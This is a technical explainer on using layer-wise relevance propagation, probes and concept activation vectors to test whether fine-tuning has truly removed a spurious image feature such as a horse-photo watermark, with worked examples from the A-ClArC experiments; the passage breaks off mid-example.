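# Using relevance maps to check whether fine-tuning has removed a learned feature

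## What would it mean for a network to lose a feature?

A neural network that classifies images learns from labelled examples, and anything that regularly appears with a label can come to affect its predictions. If many photographs labelled "horse" carry a photographer's watermark, the watermark alone may raise the network's score for "horse". Engineers who find such a dependence often correct it by training the existing network a little further, since training a new one can take far more computation. To check the correction, they can compute attribution maps before and after the change and subtract the earlier map from the later one. An attribution map scores each part of an input for its contribution to one of the network's outputs, so the difference shows where contributions rose or fell. A fall does not by itself show that the network has lost the feature, because the output can stop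 depending on a feature that the inner layers still register.

### Layers, activations and fine-tuning

A neural network is a chain of layers. The first layer receives the pixel values of the image as numbers, and every later layer receives the numbers that the layer before it produced. Inside a layer, each unit, or neuron, multiplies its incoming numbers by learned weights, adds them up together with a constant, and applies a simple non-linear function, for example one that turns negative sums into zero:

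$$a_j = \rho\Big(\sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j\Big)$$

Here $a_i$ are the incoming numbers, $w_{ij}$ the weights, $b_j$ the constant and $\rho$ the non-linear function. The result, $a_j$, is the neuron's activation. The last layer produces one number per class, called a logit, and the network predicts the class with the largest logit.

Training adjusts a network's weights in many small steps so that its predictions fit the labels better. Fine-tuning continues training a network that has already been trained, with data or an objective chosen for a new purpose. Engineers can fine-tune every layer or hold some fixed.

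A feature is any property of the input that could affect these computations, such as a colour, an outline or a watermark. Features rarely match single neurons. Information about a watermark usually spreads over many activations in a layer, and those activations also carry information about other things, so nobody can check a correction by finding the watermark neuron and seeing whether it has stopped activating.

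### Clever Hans and the horse photographs

Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic around 1900. Samek and Müller recount in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that he got about 90 percent of his answers right by reacting to the questioner. He could not answer when he could not see the human's face, according to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the same effect in machine learning. Researchers now use his name for models that give right answers by relying on an unintended cue.

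*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known case, which involves a classifier for PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in twenty object classes. The classifier was a Fisher vector model, not a neural network. This older technique summarises small image patches statistically and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The model's attribution maps for horse photographs concentrated on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse images carry a source tag. Samek and Müller trace the tags to the benchmark's makers collecting images automatically from the photo site Flickr, where horse pictures very often bore a copyright watermark.

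Two edits confirmed what the maps suggested. The Fisher vector model no longer recognised a horse when Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out of a horse photograph, and it predicted "horse" when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow. A neural network they had fine-tuned on PASCAL VOC images gave virtually the same output for the horse photograph with and without the tag. Yet the two models had almost the same average precision on horses in the test set, 80.45 percent for the Fisher vector model and 81.60 percent for the network.

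Neural networks can have the same fault. The network in that comparison partly recognised aeroplanes by the uniform blue strips that resizing had added at the image borders. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) reports a later experiment in which a neural network was trained to separate PASCAL VOC horses from ordinary ImageNet pictures. The network's maps also highlighted the watermark.

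An artifact is an input feature that accompanies a class in the training data but should not decide the prediction. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes it from a backdoor, a trigger that an attacker plants in images of many classes while changing their labels. In a backdoored image, only the trigger matches the label. An artifact appears next to genuine signs of the class, so its influence is weaker and harder to isolate. The paper shows this with a small grey patch added to images in CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. An outlier test on the network's activations identified the backdoored images perfectly, but it did hardly better than chance when the patch appeared in a quarter of the aeroplane images and no labels were changed.

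### Reliance, encoding and recovery

The two edits to the horse and car pictures test whether the network relies on a feature, meaning that its output changes when someone adds the feature to the input or removes it. The network encodes a feature if an observer can read it from the activations, whether or not the output depends on it.

A network can learn a feature well and still base many of its predictions on something else. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. When every waterbird in training stood in front of water and every landbird in front of land, accuracy was 38.4 percent on the combination of bird and background that the network classified worst. On the same birds against plain grey, it was about 94 percent.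 The network had learned to recognise the birds, but the background often had more influence on its predictions.

A harsher test used images with an easy digit in the top half and a harder object in the bottom half. In the training set, the top half predicted the label perfectly. On test images whose halves disagreed, the worst-group accuracy was zero. Yet when the bottom half was another digit or a piece of clothing, a simple classifier fitted to the last convolutional layer's activations could identify it with high accuracy. The network had encoded a useful feature that had almost no effect on its output. An unwanted feature could end up in the same state after a correction.

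Kirichenko and colleagues retrain only the last layer, on a small set of images in which the type of bird is not correlated with the background. The earlier layers do not change, so for any given image, the last layer receives the same activations as before, including any information they carried about the background. *Complexity Matters* (2024) attributes the gain from such retraining to the last layer giving substantially less weight to neurons for the spurious feature, relative to neurons for the intended one.

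Another test is whether the feature recovers after brief retraining. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied recovery in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*. They used two-layer networks trained on logical formulas, which are small enough to read the learned clauses directly from the weights. They erased one clause until the network never detected it, keeping the others intact, and then counted the epochs (passes through the training data) until the network again detected it 80 percent of the time.

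After gradient ascent, which adjusts the weights to increase the network's error on the clause, the weights encoding the clause were almost unchanged, and it came back in a median of 7 epochs of training on examples of it. When the retraining data contained only other clauses, it still came back within 60 epochs in 46 percent of runs. In another method, a new student network was trained to imitate the original on data without the clause. The student's weights did not resemble the original encoding. The clause did not come back within 60 epochs of retraining on the full dataset, but it came back in a median of 17 epochs of training on the clause alone.

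The figure of 17 shows a limit of the test, since a network can also learn a feature for the first time. Fast relearning is evidence that part of the feature remained only if it is faster than learning in a network that never had the feature. *Memory Self-Regeneration* (2025) found that some unlearned models regain erased knowledge rapidly, while others need extensive fine-tuning.

The answers can also change during a single training run. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small language models on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text from which half of the rules were missing. The share of deleted rules in the models' output soon fell from about one half to nearly zero. The internal representation of those rules stayed almost intact for orders of magnitude more steps before it began to decay. Ending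 fine-tuning when the behaviour disappeared would therefore have left the representation almost intact.

### Removal, reweighting and suppression

Three outcomes of a correction follow from these distinctions.

| Outcome | Does the output rely on the feature? | Is the feature encoded? | Does it return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | No | No | Not after brief retraining |
| Reweighting | Less than before, perhaps not at all | Yes | Probably fast, since later layers need only restore its weight |
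| Suppression | No, as long as the added operation blocks it | Yes, in the layers before the block | At once, if someone takes the operation out |

In reweighting, later layers give less weight to a feature that earlier layers still encode. Retraining the last layer on Waterbirds is a clear example. In suppression, engineers add an operation that blocks the feature without changing the learned weights.

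The literature uses these words more loosely. Luo and colleagues write of "behavioral suppression" where the weights changed but the representation survived, which the table calls reweighting. Anders and colleagues reserve "unlearning" for their method that fine-tunes the network, and say that their other method, which inserts a fixed filter, merely suppresses the artifact. But when they fine-tune against an artifact in a hidden layer, they hold that layer and all earlier ones fixed, so the artifact remains encoded there and the fine-tuning cannot remove it in the strict sense.

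### One linear classifier with two uses

Testing whether a network encodes a feature requires a second, much simpler model. Researchers run images with and without the feature through the network and record the activations $a$ at one layer. They then fit a linear classifier to these activations, leaving the network unchanged. The classifier computes $v \cdot a + b$ and predicts that the feature is present when the result is positive.

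Researchers call this classifier a probe and use its accuracy on new images to test whether the feature is encoded. That accuracy needs a baseline, because even untrained layers can raise it. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), a probe's error on handwritten digits fell from 8 percent to 2 percent after the images had passed through layers with random weights. A watermark is visible in the pixels, so a probe will probably find it in the early layers of almost any network, trained or not. A test of whether a correction ended the encoding therefore has to specify a layer, usually a deep one, and compare probe accuracy there with that in the original network and in a network that never learned the artifact.

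A probe's failure to find a feature is poor evidence that the information is absent, because a different kind of probe might have found it, as *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out. A successful probe is good evidence that the information is present, though the same work cites the worry that the probe may have detected some other property that happened to accompany the feature in its training images. Success also doesn't show that the network uses the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that activations can hold leftover information that later computation never accesses.

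The classifier's other use lies in its weight vector $v$. This vector stands at right angles to the boundary between the two sets and so gives the direction in which activations move when the feature appears. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, named it a concept activation vector, or CAV. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) describes both roles together, the probing for a concept and the normal vector of the separating plane. With the direction in hand, Kim and colleagues could ask how the logit $h_k$ of class $k$ responds to a small step along it:

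$$S = \nabla h_k(a) \cdot v$$

A positive $S$ means that slightly increasing the feature raises the logit. $S$ is a local measure, taken inside the network, of how much the logit relies on the feature. If later layers have stopped using a feature that is still encoded, we would expect high probe accuracy and an $S$ near zero.

The quality of a CAV depends on its examples. Any two sets of images yield a CAV, even random sets, so Kim and colleagues repeated the fit, typically 500 times against different random images, and kept only concepts with consistent results. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) adds that CAVs can be inconsistent between layers, can mix one concept with another, and can depend on where in the image the concept appears. Position matters for watermarks, which tend to appear in one corner.

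### Why test accuracy cannot settle the matter

Measuring accuracy again on the test set is a poor way to check whether a network has stopped using an artifact. The test images normally come from the same source as the training images, so they contain the same artifact, and using it improves the score. A network that has stopped using the watermark may now miss a few horses that it used to get right, which lowers its score. Anders and colleagues point out that successful unlearning should lower the measured accuracy, even though accuracy in real use may improve, and that this makes a corrected network hard to tell from one that fine-tuning has damaged.

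The drop in accuracy can also be too small to see. In one experiment, researchers coloured a fifth of the training images of a single handwritten digit and left all other images white. The networks scored about 99 percent on test data with the same colouring, only about 0.02 percent better than on data with no colour. When the researchers coloured every test image, some networks' scores hardly changed, while others fell to about 10 percent, which is chance level for ten digits. The ordinary test score had not distinguished networks that relied heavily on the colour from those that barely used it.

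Colouring every image produces an artifact-inserted test set, which tests reliance much better than ordinary accuracy does. The test requires an artifact that somebody has already noticed and can paste into any picture, such as a watermark. It doesn't work for other artifacts that Anders and colleagues found, such as the mannequin heads that accompany the ImageNet class "stole" or the shirt collars in a dataset of faces, because they look different in every photograph. A fall in accuracy on an artifact-inserted set also doesn't show which part of the image caused it.

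Attribution maps fill some of these gaps. They work on individual, unedited images and show which parts of an image contributed to the output. This is how Lapuschkin and colleagues found a source tag that users of the benchmark had overlooked for almost a decade. Anders and colleagues therefore judged their corrections both by accuracy on data with inserted artifacts and by the difference between maps from before and after correction. They computed the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the layers until every pixel has a share of it.

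## How are relevance maps computed and subtracted?

Layer-wise relevance propagation takes a calculation that is simple in a linear model and extends it to deep networks. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* notes that if a model computes $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$, the input $x_i$ contributes $w_i x_i$ to the result. A pixel therefore contributes only if its weight and value are both nonzero, so a watermark pixel with a large weight adds nothing to the score of a picture in which its value is zero.

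Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, contrast this with the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly. In a linear model the gradient for $x_i$ is $w_i$ for every picture, with or without the watermark. In a deep network the gradient varies with the picture, but it is noisy, and so are maps that rely on it directly. LRP instead applies the linear calculation to one layer at a time, from the output back to the pixels.

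### From the output back to the pixels

LRP begins with an ordinary forward pass. The network classifies the image, and the software keeps every activation.

The analyst then chooses an output to explain. Samek and colleagues normally take the logit of the predicted class, before the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. They also allow starting from another class, such as the correct one when the network is wrong. The output can also be something other than a class score. Anders and colleagues cut a network off after one of its layers, attached the linear classifier that defines a CAV, and ran LRP from that classifier's score. The resulting map showed which pixels the CAV responded to.

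The value of the chosen output becomes its relevance, and the other outputs start with none. Each neuron $j$ then divides its relevance $R_j$ among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed in the forward pass:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hj} + b_j}\, R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}$$

The product $a_i w_{ij}$ is neuron $i$'s contribution to neuron $j$, and the denominator is the sum of all contributions to $j$. Neuron $i$'s relevance is the sum of the amounts passed back to it from all the neurons it feeds into. The same step repeats until every pixel has a score. Max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest activation in each small area, send all their relevance back to that activation. The procedure takes about as long as one backward pass in training, and Samek and colleagues put the speed at hundreds of maps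 per second on graphics processors, so computing maps at several stages of a fine-tuning run takes little computing time.

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced the method and built it on a conservation law. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer and equals the output:

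$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j = \sum_i R_i = \dots = \sum_p R_p$$

where $p$ runs over the pixels. Conservation gives the scores a unit. If the calculation starts from a logit, a pixel with a relevance of 0.2 accounts for 0.2 of that logit.

A relevance map can satisfy conservation without being meaningful. Bach and colleagues show this with a rule that divides the output in proportion to the size of each contribution, ignoring its sign. If two inputs contribute +4 and −1 to an output of 3, the rule assigns them 2.4 and 0.6, as if both supported the class. The original contributions also add up to 3, and they correctly show that the second input is evidence against the class.

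### Why the rule changes with depth

The basic rule above can produce very large scores when a neuron's inputs nearly cancel. For example, if a neuron receives +5 from one input and −4.9 from another, its activation is 0.1. If its relevance is 1, the rule assigns +50 to the first input and −49 to the second. These scores add up to 1, but each is about fifty times the neuron's own relevance, and scores this large make a map noisy.

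The epsilon rule adds a small constant to the denominator:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\epsilon + \sum_h a_h w_{hj} + b_j}\, R_j$$

(If the sum is negative, $\epsilon$ takes a minus sign.) With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the two scores in the example shrink to +25 and −24.5. They add up to 0.5, so the rule has absorbed half of the neuron's relevance. If the neuron's activation had been 10, the same constant would have absorbed only about 1 percent. The epsilon rule mainly weakens the relevance that passes through neurons with weak or contradictory inputs.

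The gamma rule favours positive contributions. It replaces each weight with a larger one if the weight is positive and leaves negative weights alone:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i (w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_h a_h (w_{hj} + \gamma w_{hj}^+) + b_j + \gamma b_j^+}\, R_j$$

Here $w^+$ means $w$ if it is positive and zero otherwise, and likewise for $b^+$. With $\gamma = 1$, the +5 counts double, and the scores become +1.96 and −0.96, which still add up to 1. As $\gamma$ grows, the positive score approaches +1 and the negative score approaches 0. That limit is one setting of the alpha-beta rule, which redistributes relevance separately over positive and negative contributions.

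Samek and colleagues recommend the epsilon rule for layers near the output. These are usually fully connected, so each neuron receives input from the whole previous layer. Closer to the input, the network has many convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image. After so many non-linear steps, it is hard to separate the positive and negative effects of a single pixel. Samek and colleagues find it more practical to assign relevance to groups of pixels, and favoring positive contributions does this.

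The pixels themselves need another rule. Under the rules given so far, an input value of zero always gets zero relevance, whatever it depicts. The $z^B$ rule uses the fact that pixel values lie between a lowest value $l$ and a highest value $h$. It replaces the contribution $x_i w_{ij}$ with

$$(x_i - l_i)\,w_{ij}^+ + (x_i - h_i)\,w_{ij}^-$$

where $w^-$ is the negative part of the weight. A pixel with a positive weight is compared with the darkest possible pixel and one with a negative weight with the brightest, so a dark watermark can also receive relevance.

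The name "LRP" alone does not identify which rules produced a map, because papers combine the rules differently. Anders and colleagues used the epsilon rule near the output, the gamma rule in the intermediate layers and the $z^B$ rule near the input. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* pairs the epsilon rule with the alpha-beta rule. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, assigns the gamma rule to the upper layers, which contradicts the advice of Samek and colleagues.

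*Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) compared four rules on the same model, always starting from the class logit, so any difference between the maps came from the rules. A comparison of two networks instead needs the same rules and constants for both.

Conservation also depends on the rules. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats it as true by construction, while *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) finds it guaranteed only for the gamma and alpha-beta rules. Samek and colleagues add that any rule that includes the constants $b_j$ assigns them some of the relevance, which is then not assigned to any pixel. If fine-tuning changes those constants, or changes how much relevance the epsilon rule absorbs, the difference between two maps will not sum exactly to the change in the logit.

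### Integrated gradients and Grad-CAM

Maps from other attribution methods can also be subtracted. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients, which compares the input $x$ with a baseline $\bar{x}$ such as a black image. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$A_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\bar{x} + t(x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x_i}\, dt$$

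The averaging matters because the gradient at the input can be zero even when the input has affected the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, but integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 assign the input the full increase of 1.

Integrated gradients scores add up to $f(x) - f(\bar{x})$, and the method is linear, so subtracting the original network's map from the modified network's map gives exactly the map of the difference between the two functions. LRP doesn't guarantee this. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that it can give different maps for two networks that compute the same function with different weights, so an LRP difference can be non-zero where the networks behave identically. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* finds that the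 standard LRP rules avoid this problem for certain families of architecture.

The weak point of integrated gradients is the baseline image $\bar{x}$. A pixel that equals the baseline always scores zero, so a map with a black baseline would not show a black watermark. Fine-tuning can also change the model's output for the baseline image. The difference between the maps from before and after fine-tuning then sums to the change in $f(x)$ minus the change in $f(\bar{x})$.

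Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, work at the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Its activations form a stack of coarse grids $A^k$, called feature maps, each of which registers where some pattern occurs in the image. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class logit over each grid to obtain a weight $\alpha_k$. It then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero:

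$$L = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

VGG-16 takes images of 224 by 224 pixels and the grid has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell corresponds to a block of 16 by 16 pixels. A small watermark may therefore share its cell with the background. Setting negative totals to zero also loses information. If fine-tuning changes a cell's total from −1 to −4, both maps and their difference are zero there.

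### The sign of the difference

The relevance difference for input element $i$ is its relevance in the modified network minus its relevance in the original network:

$$\Delta R_i = R_i^{\text{mod}} - R_i^{\text{orig}}$$

Both maps must be computed for the same image and the same explained output, using the same rules. A negative value in the difference map means that the element has lost relevance. For example, a difference of −2 could mean that support for the class fell from 3 to 1, or that evidence against it grew from −1 to −3. The two original maps are needed to tell these cases apart.

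In their difference maps, Anders and colleagues colour lost relevance red and gained relevance blue. This is almost the opposite of the usual convention for a single map, where red marks pixels that support the class and blue marks pixels that count against it. One of their figures uses both conventions, showing maps of the CAV classifier with positive relevance in red next to difference maps in which red marks a loss.

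The order of subtraction also varies, even within that paper. One passage describes subtracting the original map from the corrected network's map and finding strong positive values, coloured red, on a watermark. In the caption for the same maps, red marks the places where the original network assigned more relevance. Both descriptions of the red areas are true only if the corrected map is subtracted from the original, which makes lost relevance positive. Readers therefore need to check the legend before comparing numbers between papers.

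Each pixel in a colour image has three input values, one per colour channel, and therefore three relevance scores. Researchers often add these scores together for display. Anders and colleagues kept them separate when they analysed digits with an artificial colour, because the colour itself was the artifact. Adding the scores could have hidden a change of +2 in one channel and −2 in another.

### A network with two inputs

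A very small network is enough to show how a difference between maps can mislead. One input is 1 when a horse is in the picture, and the other is 1 when a watermark is. Each input passes through its own hidden unit, which copies it. The last layer, or readout, then computes the logit for "horse":

$$f = 1 \times h_{\text{object}} + 3 \times h_{\text{watermark}}$$

For a watermarked picture of a horse, both hidden units are at 1 and the logit is 4. LRP divides this 4 between the units in proportion to their contributions, giving the object's unit a relevance of 1 and the watermark's unit 3. Each unit has a single input and passes its relevance on unchanged, so the map is 1 for the object and 3 for the watermark, or 75 percent of the total for the watermark.

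Suppose that fine-tuning changes only the readout, to weights of 9 for the object and 3 for the watermark. The logit rises to 12, and the map becomes 9 for the object and 3 for the watermark. The relevance difference is +8 for the object and 0 for the watermark. The watermark's relevance is still 3, although its share has fallen to 25 percent, which could be mistaken for a successful correction. Deleting the watermark confirms that its contribution is unchanged, since this lowers the logit by 3 in both networks, from 4 to 1 in the original and from 12 to 9 in the modified one.

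The watermark's relevance exactly equals the drop in the logit when it is deleted here, because the network is linear for these inputs. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) explains that in networks whose neurons turn negative sums into zero, the basic LRP rule assigns each input a relevance of roughly its value multiplied by its gradient. This implicitly compares the input with an input of zero. In a deeper network, deleting the watermark can switch other neurons on or off, so the drop in the logit may differ from the relevance.

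The modified network is better on some pictures but not others. For a watermarked horse, the object now supplies most of the logit, so the prediction would be more likely to hold without the watermark. For a car with the watermark pasted onto it, the object input is 0 and the horse logit is 3 both before and after fine-tuning, so if the car logit is 2, both networks classify the car as a horse.

### What normalising hides

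Researchers often normalise a map before they display it, for example by dividing every score by the largest absolute score. This changes only the brightness of the colours in a single map, but normalising two maps before subtracting them can distort the difference. In the two-input network, dividing by the largest score gives 0.33 and 1 for the map from before fine-tuning, and 1 and 0.33 for the map from afterwards. The difference for the watermark is then −0.67, although its contribution to the logit has not changed. Dividing by the total instead gives −0.5, so a red patch would appear on the watermark with either method.

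Normalising after the subtraction is safer. The raw difference of +8 and 0 becomes +1 and 0, which preserves the signs but loses the size of the change. Anders and colleagues report a similar concern about their own heatmaps, which they scaled by the largest absolute relevance. After a correction aimed at an artifact, the rounded corners of some photographs, one heatmap seemed to show more relevance on the corners. They suggest that the scaling may have contributed.

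Normalising can also hide a real fall in relevance. The table adds two more readouts to the example, one with both original weights halved and one whose output does not depend on the watermark.

| Readout weights (object, watermark) | Logit | Watermark's relevance | Watermark's share | Logit lost when the watermark is deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 (original) | 4 | 3 | 75% | 3 |
| 9 and 3 | 12 | 3 | 25% | 3 |
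| 0.5 and 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 75% | 1.5 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

With the halved weights, the watermark's relevance falls by half, but the normalised maps are identical, so their difference is zero. One argument for normalising is that if fine-tuning halves the logits of all classes together, their ranking and the network's predictions stay the same, yet the raw difference would show a loss of relevance everywhere.

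Neither raw nor normalised maps are sufficient without the logits from before and after fine-tuning. If relevance is conserved, multiplying the watermark's share in a normalised map by the logit gives the watermark's contribution. For example, 75 percent of a logit of 4 and 25 percent of a logit of 12 are both 3. With raw maps, a reader can use the logits to check whether a drop in the watermark's relevance merely follows a general fall.

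The watermark's hidden unit still has an activation of 1 in every row, so even the readout that gives the watermark no relevance reweights the feature rather than removing it.

### Which output the map explains

A prediction depends on the logits of all the classes, so a correction can work without changing the relevance map for the class it concerns.

Suppose the two-input network also has a "car" logit, which is 0 for every input before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning leaves the horse logit's weights at 1 and 3 but also gives the watermark a weight of 3 for "car". The relevance map for the horse logit is still 1 and 3, so the relevance difference is zero everywhere. Yet the watermark now raises both logits equally, so it no longer affects the probability of "horse". Deleting it from a horse picture lowered that probability from 98 to 73 percent in the original network, but in the modified network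 the probability is 73 percent with or without it. A map computed for the horse logit minus the car logit does show the change, with a relevance difference of −3 for the watermark.

Published studies explain different kinds of output. LRP studies usually start from a logit, whereas *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) gives the log-probability of a class as an example of an output for integrated gradients. A log-probability depends on the logits of all the classes, so it would have changed in the example above. But small changes are hard to see in probabilities spread over 1,000 ImageNet classes, so Anders and colleagues compared logits in one of their evaluations.

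The analyst also has to compute both maps for the same class. If the analyst instead uses whichever class each network predicts, and fine-tuning changes the prediction from "horse" to "car", the subtraction compares evidence for a horse with evidence for a car. The watermark may then appear to lose relevance only because the class changed.

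## What happened to the maps when networks were fine-tuned against an artifact?

Anders and colleagues subtracted relevance maps to check a correction method they called augmentative class artifact compensation, or A-ClArC. They posted the work in December 2019, revised it a year later, and published the final version in *Information Fusion* in 2022. The experiments therefore use older image classifiers, the largest of which is VGG-16, a design from 2014.

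### Adding the artifact to every class

To make a network ignore an artifact, such as a watermark on horse pictures, A-ClArC inserts the artifact into images of all classes, leaves their labels unchanged and continues training. The watermark then appears on cars and aeroplanes as well as on horses, so it no longer helps to predict the label.

The rate at which an artifact is inserted into other classes affects what the network can learn from it. If there are ten classes of equal size and the artifact appears only in a fifth of the images of one class, any image with the artifact belongs to that class. If it appears in a fifth of the images of every class, the probability is 10 percent, the same as for any image. But if it is added to every image of the other nine classes and the first class is unchanged, the probability falls to about 2 percent, and the network can learn to treat the artifact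 as evidence against the first class.

The two-input network from the previous section shows how this training changes a relevance map. The horse logit gives the object a weight of 1 and the watermark a weight of 3. Suppose a second logit, for cars, gives a car a weight of 1 and the watermark a weight of 0. For a car with a pasted watermark, the horse logit is 3 and the car logit is 1, so the network assigns "horse" a probability of 88 percent. Training on this picture with cross-entropy, the usual objective, lowers the watermark's weight for "horse" in proportion to that error. Training on a watermarked horse raises the same weight, but the network already assigns "horse" a probability of 98 percent for that picture, so the increase is about fifty times smaller.

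The two pushes balance when the watermark raises both logits equally. With plain gradient descent on the readout, every step that lowers the watermark's weight for "horse" raises its weight for "car" by the same amount, so both weights end at 1.5. The watermark then has no effect on the prediction, but it still has a relevance of 1.5 in the map for the horse logit. The relevance difference is therefore −1.5, where a reader might expect −3.

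This leftover shrinks as the number of classes grows. If the watermark starts with a weight of 3 for one class and 0 for 99 others, and training spreads the total evenly, each class ends with a weight of 0.03. A map for a single logit therefore checks this kind of correction better when a network has many classes than when it has two.

### Coloured digits

Anders and colleagues' simplest experiment was the one with coloured digits described earlier, which used MNIST, a dataset of small handwritten digits. When every test image had the colour, some networks' accuracy fell from about 99 percent to about 10 percent, roughly what a network would score if it assigned every coloured image to the one digit that had been coloured in training.

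Ordinary accuracy had hidden the problem because using colour could barely raise it. Only about 2 percent of the images have colour. If a network that looks only at shapes gets 1 percent of the digits wrong, colour can correct at most 1 percent of those 2 percent, or 0.02 percent of the test set, which is about the gain that the networks showed. This may also be why some networks hardly used the colour. Shape alone already classifies nearly every coloured digit, so learning the colour too improves training results very little, and chance differences between training runs could decide how much a network relies on it.

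After fine-tuning with A-ClArC, accuracy on the fully coloured images recovered. This is good evidence that the networks relied less on the colour, because the researchers had created the artifact and could insert exactly the same one into any image, which is rarely possible with artifacts in real datasets.

Maps are harder to read for coloured digits than for watermarks because the colour covers the same pixels as the digit's strokes. Relevance on a stroke could come from its shape or its colour, and a correction can succeed without moving relevance from one place to another. The separate scores for the three colour channels are therefore important.

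### ImageNet and the control network

Anders and colleagues then studied naturally occurring artifacts. They fine-tuned VGG-16 on 100 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes for 10 epochs and examined the classes "jigsaw puzzle", "carton", "garbage truck" and "stole".

They also fine-tuned a control network, which they called the baseline. It started from the same original network and used the same settings, but its training images had no inserted artifacts. Any further training changes a network's weights and therefore its maps, even if nobody tries to correct anything. If relevance on a watermark falls by 2 in the corrected network and by 1.5 in the control network, only the remaining 0.5 is evidence for the correction. The original network drops out of this comparison:

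$$(R^{\text{mod}} - R^{\text{orig}}) - (R^{\text{control}} - R^{\text{orig}}) = R^{\text{mod}} - R^{\text{control}}$$

The researchers found the artifacts with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which computes attribution maps for many images and groups similar maps together. A group whose maps all highlight the same corner may reveal a watermark. Images found this way are ones in which the artifact had unusually high relevance in the original network. Some of that relevance could fall after any retraining, just as an exceptionally high test score tends to be followed by a lower one. A control is particularly useful here because the control network should show the same fall.

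The researchers compared maps from several points during training, with red marking lost relevance. If the correction worked, the artifact should turn red and the object should change much less. Strong red areas did appear on a watermark, but the result for the rounded corners, described earlier, was less clear.

In the corrected network, the changes in the maps varied in intensity during training but stayed in the same location. The stable location is more informative, because steady pressure against one feature should keep affecting the same region, whereas random changes in the weights would probably affect different parts of an image at different times. The intensity is harder to interpret because it also depends on how each map is scaled.

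A stable location also doesn't show that the correction is complete. A map of the change in relevance has a red patch in the same place whether the watermark's relevance falls from 3 to 2 or from 3 to 0. A reader needs the corrected network's own map as well to see how much relevance remains.

### Inserting the artifact into a hidden layer

Some artifacts, such as the mannequin heads in pictures labeled "stole", can't simply be pasted into other pictures. For these, Anders and colleagues changed the network's activations instead of the pixels.

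This version of A-ClArC starts with a CAV, the artifact's direction in a layer's activations. During fine-tuning, the researchers mix the CAV into the activations of images from all classes, so that the later layers receive roughly what they would receive if the artifact were in the picture. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe the step as adding the artifact's component to each sample through projection. For a CAV $v$ of length 1, such a step can take the form

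$$a' = a + (c - v \cdot a)\,v$$

Here $v \cdot a$ measures how much of the artifact's direction the activations already contain, and $c$ is the typical amount for images with the artifact. The formula raises $v \cdot a$ to $c$ and leaves the components orthogonal to $v$ unchanged. The method's projection variant uses the same direction to block the artifact without fine-tuning.

Anders and colleagues tried the insertion at layers 0, 4 and 10 of VGG-16. Each time, they froze the network up to and including that layer and fine-tuned only the layers after it. Freezing keeps the CAV valid, because if those layers changed during fine-tuning, the artifact might move the activations in a new direction while the training continued to insert the old one.

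Choosing an early layer leaves most of the network trainable, but its activations are still close to the pixels, where a single direction is unlikely to capture an object as variable as a mannequin head. A later layer may represent the object more consistently, but it leaves fewer layers to train. In either case, the frozen layers stay the same, so fine-tuning can succeed only by reweighting their outputs.

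### Why accuracy needed a second check

The researchers tested corrections by measuring accuracy on data with the artifact inserted. For pasted watermarks and coloured digits, this directly tests reliance on the artifact. When the artifact is inserted in a hidden layer, the test can become circular, because the same CAV is used to create both the training and test data. If the CAV represents something other than the artifact, fine-tuning trains the network to ignore that instead, and the test only confirms that it does.

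A small example shows how much the test can mislead. Suppose a layer has two activations, and a real watermark raises only the second, by 1. The correct direction is (0, 1), but the fitted CAV is (0.6, 0.8), perhaps because the watermarked photographs were also slightly brighter. The two activations have weights of 0 and 3 in the horse logit.

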